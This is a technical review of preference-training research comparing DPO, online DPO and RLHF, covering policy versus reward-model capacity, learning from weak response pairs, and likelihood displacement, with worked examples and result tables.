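| Policy | Formal (−2) | Casual (−20) | Bland (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −7.33 |
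| DPO, equal pair counts | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 | −3.43 |
| Online DPO | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | −4.85 |
| Two-stage RLHF, true reward | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −2.04 |
| Best tabular policy | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.24 |

RLHF uses the size of the rewards, so it allows many more formal replies in order to eliminate the casual ones. Online DPO uses the percentage of comparisons each reply wins. Judges prefer the formal reply to the casual one almost 100% of the time, and still would if the casual reply's reward were −200. Online DPO's policy would then hardly change, and its average reward would be about −40, while RLHF would keep the average near −2.

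Online DPO even does worse than offline DPO here. As the formal reply becomes common, it is compared more often with the bland reply. The bland reply wins 88% of these comparisons, which holds the policy back. The equal counts in the offline dataset happen to suit this problem better.

### Why the policy has the harder target

When only one of the two classes is inadequate, Shi and colleagues expect it to be the policy class more often than the reward class. They argue that a reward model can score a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time and has to choose the first token before the rest exists. To choose well, it must represent how good each unfinished response is likely to become.

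For a partial response $y_{1:t}$, that value is

$$q(y_{1:t})=\beta\log\sum_s \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid y_{1:t})\,\exp\!\big(q(y_{1:t},s)/\beta\big),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible next tokens. For a finished response, $q$ is simply the reward $r^*(y)$. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each next token by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(y_{1:t},s)-q(y_{1:t})}{\beta}\Big).$$

The value $q$ is a kind of average over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the reference policy, so it depends on both the reward and the reference policy.

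Suppose a reply can open with "Sure" or "Well", and $\beta=1$. The reference policy always follows "Well" with an ending of reward 2. It follows "Sure" with an ending of reward 4 in 10% of cases and reward 0 in the rest. The value of "Sure" is then $\log(0.9+0.1e^4)=1.85$, below the 2 for "Well", so the best policy has a slightly lower ratio of "Sure" to "Well" than the reference. If the reference followed "Sure" with the good ending 20% of the time, the value would be 2.46, and the best policy would have a higher ratio than the reference. A reward model only has to learn the rewards of the finished replies, which are 4, 0 and 2 in both cases.

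A simple reward can thus produce a complicated target for the policy. If the policy class has features that can represent the reward but not this mixture, a reward model built on those features is adequate but the policy is not.

### Two tokens and a sparse reward

Even when the policy class does contain its target, learning it may take more data. Shi and colleagues prove this with responses of just two tokens, $y$ and then $\omega$. Each token comes with $d$ features, written $\psi$. With $\beta=1$, the true reward is

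$$r^*(y,\omega)=u^\top\psi(y)+\psi_1(y,\omega),$$

where $\psi_1$ is the first feature of the second token. The weight vector $u$ is sparse: only $k$ of its $d$ entries differ from zero, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Most features of the first token are irrelevant to the reward.

A reward model can use $u$ itself as its first-token weights. The policy's weights $\theta$ have to satisfy

$$\theta^\top\psi(y)=u^\top\psi(y)+\log \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y)}\big[e^{\psi_1(y,\omega)}\big]+\text{constant}.$$

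The extra term comes from normalisation. Because the probabilities of the second token must sum to one after every first token, normalisation subtracts a different amount from the implicit reward for each $y$, which the first-token weights must add back. If the term isn't linear in $\psi(y)$, the policy class is misspecified. If it is linear, the class contains the target, but the term can involve all $d$ features, in which case $\theta$ is no longer sparse.

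The theorems give both learners the correct weights for the second token and $n$ comparisons from which to learn the first-token weights. Up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, the estimation error of the policy is at least $d/n$, whereas a reward learner that exploits sparsity can bring its own down to

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

When only 5 of 1,000 features matter, the policy needs on the order of 1,000 comparisons and the reward model on the order of 35.

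The estimator that attains the faster rate can be very slow to compute. It restricts the number of non-zero weights, which in the worst case means searching through the possible sets of features, and there are about eight trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but for this estimator Shi and colleagues prove only the weaker rate $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 10,000 comparisons, this gives a bound of 0.06 for the reward model, against 0.1 for the policy. Beyond about 29,000 comparisons the reward model's bound is larger, so in this example the theorem guarantees it an advantage only for small datasets.

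The result also depends on the reward learner using a method that searches for sparse weights. A reward model with $d$ features fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, which does not favour sparse weights, would also have an error of order $d/n$. Developers do not normally add a sparsity constraint when they train a reward model, so the result carries over to language models only if their training favours simple rewards for some other reason. DPO's data does contain the information needed to find the sparse weights. The reference policy is known, so a learner could compute the extra term, subtract it and search for sparse weights in what remains. However, the standard way of writing the policy hides the sparsity, and DPO has no step that recovers it. The construction is an example of the broader idea that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one.

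### GPT-2 with half its blocks frozen

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers labeled for safety and general quality, and used the resulting model as the starting policy. They used an existing reward model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

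For the weak policy, they froze the first half of the transformer's blocks (its stacked layers) and trained the rest. For the weak reward model, they trained only the last block and a linear output head. The strong policy used the whole network, and the strong reward model was the true reward. They compared online DPO with a pairwise policy gradient method, which they preferred to PPO for its stability, and ran both for three iterations.

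| Policy | Reward model | Range of the plotted scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | −0.6 to 0.8 | RL ahead, by more when rewards are larger |
| Weak | Strong | −0.6 to 0.1 | RL ahead |
| Strong | Weak | −0.6 to 0.4 | Online DPO ahead |
| Weak | Weak | −0.8 to −0.1 | A gap, which they attribute to the very weak reward model |

The ranges are approximate and cover both methods.

The results agree with the theory when one model is weak. When both are strong, the theory predicts a tie only after perfect optimisation, which three iterations may not reach. Shi and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and found that reinforcement learning's lead grew with the multiplier. The difference between the two losses may explain this. The policy gradient method squares the difference between the true and the implicit reward gap, so a large error produces a large step.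 The size of a DPO step depends on the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 however large the reward gap is. The same saturation caused online DPO to treat −20 and −200 alike.

Online DPO's win over RLHF with a weak reward model is less informative. Online DPO trained on preferences computed directly from the true reward, while RLHF used only a poor approximation of it, and almost any method should do better with the true reward. The comparison also mixes the effects of limited capacity and finite training data, since the weak reward model had both limits and the strong one did not have to be learned.

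Freezing the lower half of the layers shrinks the policy class, because the full network can produce every policy that the upper half can, while the upper half can't change the features it receives from the lower half. The experiment doesn't show whether $\pi^*$ lies inside the larger class and outside the smaller one, as the theory requires. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks of nearly 20 million parameters each, so the weak policy could still adjust about 350 million parameters, which may be ample for the few thousand prompts in such an experiment. With the same learning rate and number of steps, a network with half its blocks frozen will also usually change less in training, so it would score lower after three iterations even if it could eventually match the full network. Training the partly frozen policy to imitate the best policy found by the full network would distinguish limited expressiveness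 from slower training, because any error that persisted after long training would be due to limited expressiveness.

A second experiment tested the prediction about sample size. Shi and colleagues trained offline DPO and a reward model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and measured how often each ranked evaluation pairs correctly. With fewer pairs, the reward model was more accurate than DPO, both for safety labels and for labels of general quality. Accuracy for safety was roughly 54% to 64%, although all the models ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. Both methods therefore overfit considerably, and a simpler target should help most in that situation. However, the experiment did not measure whether the true reward is sparse, and more accurate ranking does not necessarily produce a better policy.

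### Shuffled data and policies of up to 11 billion parameters

In an older study with larger models, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied both coverage and policy size. They trained T5 language models with the IPO loss, offline on a fixed dataset and online on new pairs sampled from the current policy. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, both to relabel four public datasets and to measure how often each trained policy beat a fixed opponent.

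The online version took its labels from a second preference model of 770 million parameters, trained on the same relabelled dataset as the offline version, so it received no extra judgements from the model that had relabelled the data. Online training still did better on all four datasets. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, it generally won more often, and its best result was higher.

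One possible explanation was coverage, since an online run includes many more kinds of response. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, in its original order, and confirmed that offline training on this record reproduced the run. They then shuffled the record and trained offline again. The responses and labels were the same, but the result was little better than training on the original dataset. Performance fell only when the order was heavily disturbed. On the fourth dataset, Chatbot Arena, which consists of users' side-by-side comparisons of chatbots, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

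This is evidence that coverage isn't a complete explanation. It doesn't contradict the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, because no saved training run provides global coverage or guarantees an accurate implicit reward.

A policy class that cannot represent $\pi^*$ would explain why the order of the training pairs matters. In the one-parameter example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, DPO reaches $\theta=-0.43$ with equal pair counts and $-0.87$ with online sampling. Shuffling the pairs from the online run mixes early and late samples, so training on them would give a value between the two. A tabular policy would reach $\pi^*$ from any of these datasets, in any order, if it trained for long enough. If limited capacity is why order matters, a larger policy should lose less from shuffling.

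Tang and colleagues' test of size partly fits that prediction. They repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and measured the best offline results against the best online result at each size. The gap between online training and training on shuffled data shrank considerably as the policy grew on two of the three datasets, but the trend was unclear on the third, Chatbot Arena. The gap for the ordinary offline dataset also shrank, but much more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would close. A larger policy apparently made better use of data with good coverage but helped less when coverage was poor.

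The test of policy size has two confounds. The small preference model stayed at 770 million parameters throughout, so increasing the policy's size also made the reward model weaker by comparison. This moves the experiment towards the case that Shi and colleagues describe as favouring DPO, which could explain part of the narrowing. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps to save computation.

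The loss also mattered. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, shuffled data gave results close to those of online training. Coverage was then nearly sufficient, which suggests that the sensitivity to data order comes from the contrastive loss as much as from the policy class.

Their measurements are also relevant to the claim that the policy has a harder target than the preference model. The 770-million-parameter preference models ranked about 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while the policies from offline training peaked at about 70%. Tang and colleagues suspect that ranking by the likelihoods of two whole responses is the harder optimisation problem. But their preference model reads both responses together, which gives it information the policy lacks when scoring each one separately, so the two models differ in more than their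 targets.

### Newer tests at different sizes

In more recent experiments, the gap between online and offline methods doesn't narrow steadily as models grow. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares training methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times the resources. At 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for DPO.

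The explanation in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* is that the larger model writes enough correct solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. This has little to do with whether the policy class contains $\pi^*$. A model that almost never solves a problem produces almost nothing to reward, even if some setting of its weights would solve every problem. Scaling up a pretrained model changes both its policy class and its starting policy. The change in starting policy affects online training more directly than offline training, because only online training depends on the model's own samples.

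The ranking of offline methods also changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, only one of 20 DPO variants, each trained with five seeds, differed significantly from DPO. That variant was SimPO, which drops the reference policy from the loss, and it performed worse than DPO. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest accuracy of the offline methods. A ranking measured at one size is therefore weak evidence for the ranking at another.

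*OffSeeker* (2026) reports how much offline DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning for research agents, which are models that search the web over many steps. It tests three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, the gains were 5.9, 3.9 and 3.0 points from the smallest model to the largest. On the Chinese-language benchmark BrowseComp-ZH, they were 0.4, 2.4 and 2.4 points. These trends run in opposite directions and may be mostly noise. The GAIA percentages fit the commonly used set of 103 text-only questions, and if that set was used, the gains amount to six, four and three more correct answers. DPO still helps at 14 billion parameters, but without an online run for comparison, we can't tell how much more reward was achievable.

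Changing the width of a small network comes closer to varying capacity alone. In a test with noisy preference labels and ten seeds, *ADPO* (2025) reports scores of 0.420, 0.440 and 0.416 for standard DPO with small, medium and large networks. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to overfitting, since a larger network can memorise more of the wrong labels. Its own variant, which ties updates more closely to the reference policy and uses soft labels, scored 0.516, 0.716 and 0.718 with the same three sizes, so extra capacity can improve the policy in this test under a different training method.

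## Training on pairs worse than the model's own output

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models with up to 8 billion parameters can improve when every response they train on is no better than what they already write. Unlike experiments on capacity, it varies the data rather than the policy. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, called the delta, even when both are poor. For the hypothesis to hold on a dataset, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses must fail to help the model, and preference training on the pairs must lift the model above the quality of those responses.

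The first test used UltraFeedback without the responses from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before training on this data. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

In a second test, the chosen responses came from the model itself, so none could exceed its ability. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts. DPO with the 8B model's answers as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it unlikely that DPO would have produced the gain regardless of which answers were chosen.

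The largest effect came from a toy measure of quality, the number of bold headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per reply when asked to include some.

| Training | Headings in chosen reply | Headings in rejected reply | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
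| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

The rule that updates follow feature differences predicts this result. The replies in a pair differ consistently only in their number of headings, so training keeps raising the weight on headings. The data support only the claim that three headings are better than two, and they set no point at which to stop. The trained model succeeds by the chosen measure, but in the example that Geng and colleagues print, it puts almost every word in bold, which no reader would want.

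### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

The main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised stage of Tülu 3. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects responses from many models, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, and uses GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in the same family write all the rejected ones, without checking which were better. This cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original and saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o fees.

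The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning and instruction following. The last two columns split the benchmarks by whether the model that wrote the chosen responses scored below or above Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

| Training pairs | Chosen model's average | Tülu after DPO (57.2 before) | Mean change where the chosen model was weaker | Mean change where it was stronger |
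|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | +1.7 (9 benchmarks) | +8.7 (1) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | +1.3 (7) | +8.4 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | +2.6 (4) | +8.1 (7) |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | – | – |

The best weak dataset matches the original one. Its 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done.

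Splitting the averages makes the result less dramatic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 and Tülu-3-8B-SFT only 31.2, so these "weak" responses contain a good deal of mathematics that the student lacks. Most of the total gain comes from benchmarks like this. But the student also improved in 17 of the 20 cases where the chosen model was weaker, which directly supports the hypothesis.

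GSM8K is the clearest example. Tülu-3-8B-SFT solved 76.0% of the problems and Llama 3.2 3B solved 75.7%. DPO on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5%. According to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, supervised fine-tuning lowered Tülu's score to 70.3% when it used the 3B model's responses and to 46.4% when it used the 1B model's.

The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when the model was trained on its own preference data. Having GPT-4o relabel the best weak dataset did not help. The average was 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's response always counted as better. SimPO gave 62.4 on the same pairs. Earlier, in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) had transferred the effect of alignment training from a weak model to a stronger one and found that the effect could grow in the transfer.

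It is less clear what the student learns from the pairs. Some chosen responses are correct where the rejected ones are not, and others add detail or reasoning. The rejected responses are also longer, by a wide margin for the smallest models. Those from Qwen 2.5 0.5B average 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the 1.5B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, so the student may be learning partly to avoid such repetition.

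To find out how large a delta is needed, they trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they reached the student's own level, but added little beyond that. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

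Training on two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's also lowered average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the pairs favor responses from the less resistant model. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B. Geng and colleagues also suggest that the shared prompts are partly responsible,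 which fits the drop to 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 pairs.

### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. Its correct label is 1 if $\theta^{*\top}x\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The student has weights $\theta_0$, and two teachers with weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ supply the chosen label $y_c$ and the rejected label $y_r$. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Accuracy is 100% at 0° and falls by 10 points for every 18°. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their weights are 36°, 54° and 72° from $\theta^*$.

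The loss is $-[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$. In its gradient, the terms that involve the student's current prediction cancel, and a training step adds

$$\eta\,(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

to the weights. This is the feature-difference rule again, with $yx$ as the features of label $y$. The factor that shrinks DPO's steps as a pair becomes well separated is missing, because this loss omits the $\log\sigma$. Inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the step is proportional to

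$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three angles. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which here is $0.59-0.31=0.28$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, however bad both are.

The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors, and these can do damage. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three weight vectors, scaled to length one, that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. A small amount of training helps the student if

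$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,e_0^\top(e_c-e_r).$$

The right-hand side measures how much the delta reinforces the student's existing mistakes. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right-hand side is close to zero in high dimensions, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student for the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions.

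Assuming random errors is a strong assumption for language models that learned from much the same text. The next table gives results for three arrangements of the errors, with the same three accuracies and the averaged step. "Imitation" is supervised training on the chosen teacher's labels, and it always ends at that teacher's 70% accuracy.

| Teachers' errors | Best accuracy during imitation | Best accuracy during delta training | Delta training without end |
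|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the student's and to each other | 81.8% | 80.2% | 57% |
| Both in the same direction as the student's | 80% (at the start) | 100% | 85% |
| Only the chosen teacher's in the student's direction | 80% (at the start) | 80% (at the start) | 57% |

When the models' errors are unrelated, which is roughly the case the theorem relies on, the delta helps slightly, and imitation helps more if it stops at the right moment. This doesn't explain why imitation harmed the language models, but the second row does, where all three models make the same kind of mistake. Imitating a worse model then strengthens the student's mistake. The rejected teacher makes that mistake more strongly than the chosen one, so training on the difference between them moves the student away from it. Geng and colleagues did not measure how much their language models' errors overlap.

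In the first row, training for too long leaves the student less accurate than either teacher, so the theorem fixes the length of training. The experimental results partly support this, since using only part of the weak dataset usually gave slightly better results than using all of it.

The proof also assumes that the student class contains the perfect classifier and that one set of weights serves every input. A tabular student, with a separate parameter for each input, would adopt the chosen teacher's label wherever the teachers disagree, which is on about 44% of the training inputs. If errors were unrelated, its accuracy on those inputs would drop from about 78% to 61%, and its answers to new inputs would not change. With shared weights, training on the same labels improves the student because it averages the teachers' disagreements over many inputs, leaving the direction they have in common.

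### Evidence that the chosen response dominates

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion: the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result, and the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. Its experiments also start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and DPO then trained the model on different pairings of them. The results below are for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's chat replies to those of a fixed baseline model, corrected for length. The other four benchmarks cover knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and instruction following.

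| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best adds 4.4 points to the average, while degrading the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.3. In a further experiment, better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap in reward score was held roughly constant. Widening the gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held fixed.

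The paper's theory assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$. The paper infers from this that DPO can't be expected to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

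But the same formula predicts delta learning when the rejected responses are worse than the reference. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference is right 80% of the time, the chosen responses 70% and the rejected responses 60%. The trained policy is then right 86% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.7% with $\beta=0.1$. If the rejected responses come from the reference instead, accuracy with $\beta=1$ falls to 70%, the same as the chosen responses.

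Even a tabular policy could make this gain, given many samples of both answers to the same question. Geng and colleagues had one pair per prompt and tested on different questions, so their gains required the policy to generalize across prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* claims that DPO can't promote unseen responses, but its proof updates each response's log-ratio separately, as if responses shared no parameters. Applied to a real language model, the claim would rule out both this generalization and the paper's own improvements on benchmark questions.

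A third result covers DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses that are continually sampled from the current policy. For small $\beta$, this is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty, because the push away from a policy's own samples averages to zero. Consistent with this, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on UltraFeedback, and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8.

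Much of the difference between the two studies is in how good the chosen responses were compared with the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning on the best tier nearly tripled the student's AlpacaEval 2 score, so those responses were far better than its own, and it could learn from them directly. Geng and colleagues worked mostly with responses that make a model worse when it imitates them, so the model can learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Low-over-worst pairs still improved the student by 5.3 points on average, as the delta hypothesis would predict. If all the gaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were already past the point where Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, making the rejected responses worse would have added little.

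The two papers still disagree about how much it helps to use chosen responses better than the student's. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit, whereas the table above shows steady gains up to the best tier. They tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for each dataset, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used one setting throughout, which may have suited some datasets better than others. Almost half of the 4.4-point gain also comes from AlpacaEval 2, which carries far less weight in Geng and colleagues' average of eleven benchmarks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* doesn't report how its reward model rates the student's own replies, so we can't tell which tiers lie above the student's level.

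Both studies change the data and hold the architecture fixed within each comparison, so neither isolates the effect of the policy class. The gains on new questions must come from shared parameters, but any claim about how much they depend on the network's size or structure is inferred from theory. Training networks of different capacity but equal initial skill on the same weak pairs would test such a claim.

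### What later models adopted

The open model Olmo 3 was also trained on the quality difference between paired responses, but the better responses did not come from a weak model. For its reasoning version, the developers paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses made the model worse, although Qwen3 32B outscores the supervised Olmo 3 models on most of the benchmarks. Imitating a stronger model can apparently stop helping before the imitating model performs as well.

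DPO on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The developers found that DPO training needs to stop early, and that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly.

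For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without extended reasoning, its developers combined such pairs with pairs labelled by a language-model judge, and using both kinds gave larger gains than using either alone. Geng and Lambert recall having to deliberately include weak models in the judge's pool and use the worst response as the rejected one. They also recall side effects that the original research had not studied, such as models introducing themselves as ChatGPT or Qwen. Starting DPO from a weaker supervised model sometimes gave a much better result than starting from the best one. They add that the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, arrived at a similar setup.

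The closest thing to a comparison of architectures used the same Olmo 3 pairs. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* says that plain DPO on these pairs left it less accurate than the supervised model, while the same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched those mechanisms off, DPO improved response quality and preserved the model's reasoning. The architecture had not changed, so the original drop came from the training procedure and does not measure what a mixture-of-experts policy can express.

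## Training that raises responses of opposite meaning

When DPO improves a model using weak pairs, it does so by extending the difference between two seen responses to responses outside the data. The same process can make a model worse, even on the prompts it trained on. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where the probability of chosen responses falls along with the training loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

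### One prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the supervised fine-tuning stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. After brief supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers and kept the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

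| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall in the chosen answer's probability | Answers of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

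Answers with a different meaning gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected answers were close in meaning. In the other rows, most of the lost probability went to another form of the same word. These models have separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", with and without a leading space, so this change is harmless.

The table shows the largest fall between any earlier and later step, and the step-by-step results are less alarming. After five steps of training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a leading space. Llama 3 8B also recovered. After five steps, "Maybe", "Perhaps", "No" and "Never" were each among the biggest gainers in one of five runs, but by step 25 "Sure" had gained 0.85 on average. In Gemma 2B, "No" gained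 0.82 in the first five steps, and answers meaning yes were among the biggest gainers in at most three of ten runs. The shift toward the opposite answer was therefore temporary, but real training runs often show the model each pair only once and could stop before the shift reverses.

The effect requires neither the DPO loss nor supervised fine-tuning. With IPO, "Yes" gained 0.50 in OLMo 1B by step 25 before "no" replaced it. When Razin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, "Yes" was among the biggest gainers after five steps in seven of ten Gemma 2B runs.

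### From "Never" past "No" to "Yes"

A language model predicts a token in two stages. The network first turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. It then multiplies $h$ by a separate vector for each token, the unembedding $W_z$, to get that token's logit. If DPO can move $h$ freely, a training step moves it along $W_+ - W_-$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The logit of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

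$$W_z^\top\,(W_+ - W_-).$$

This is the same update rule as for log-linear policies, with unembeddings as the features. Unembeddings often encode meaning linearly, so the difference between the unembeddings of two similar words may point towards a word with a different meaning, in which case the update raises that word's logit.

For example, suppose unembeddings have one coordinate, agreement, which is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". Fixed offsets set the starting probabilities, and training changes only $h$. The coordinate for "No" minus the coordinate for "Never" is +1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes $h$ towards agreement.

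| Movement of $h$ | Never (rejected) | No (chosen) | Yes (unseen) | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 46 |

The loss falls in every row because the ratio grows. As in Song and colleagues' example, the three tokens lie on a line with the chosen one in the middle. Here, however, the reward drops beyond the chosen token, and the comparison can't reveal the drop.

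In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which helps raise the chosen token's probability. This part of the update raises the logit of "No" in proportion to $\|h\|^2$, lowers that of "Never" by the same amount, and doesn't change that of "Yes". In the example, the log-probability of "No" initially changes at a rate proportional to $-0.25+0.2\|h\|^2$, so it would rise if $\|h\|^2$ exceeded 1.25. Razin and colleagues derive the general formula, in which a large inner product $W_+^\top W_-$ lowers the chosen token's log-probability, as do likely tokens whose unembeddings align with $W_+-W_-$. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas a transformer's weights link the embeddings of different texts.

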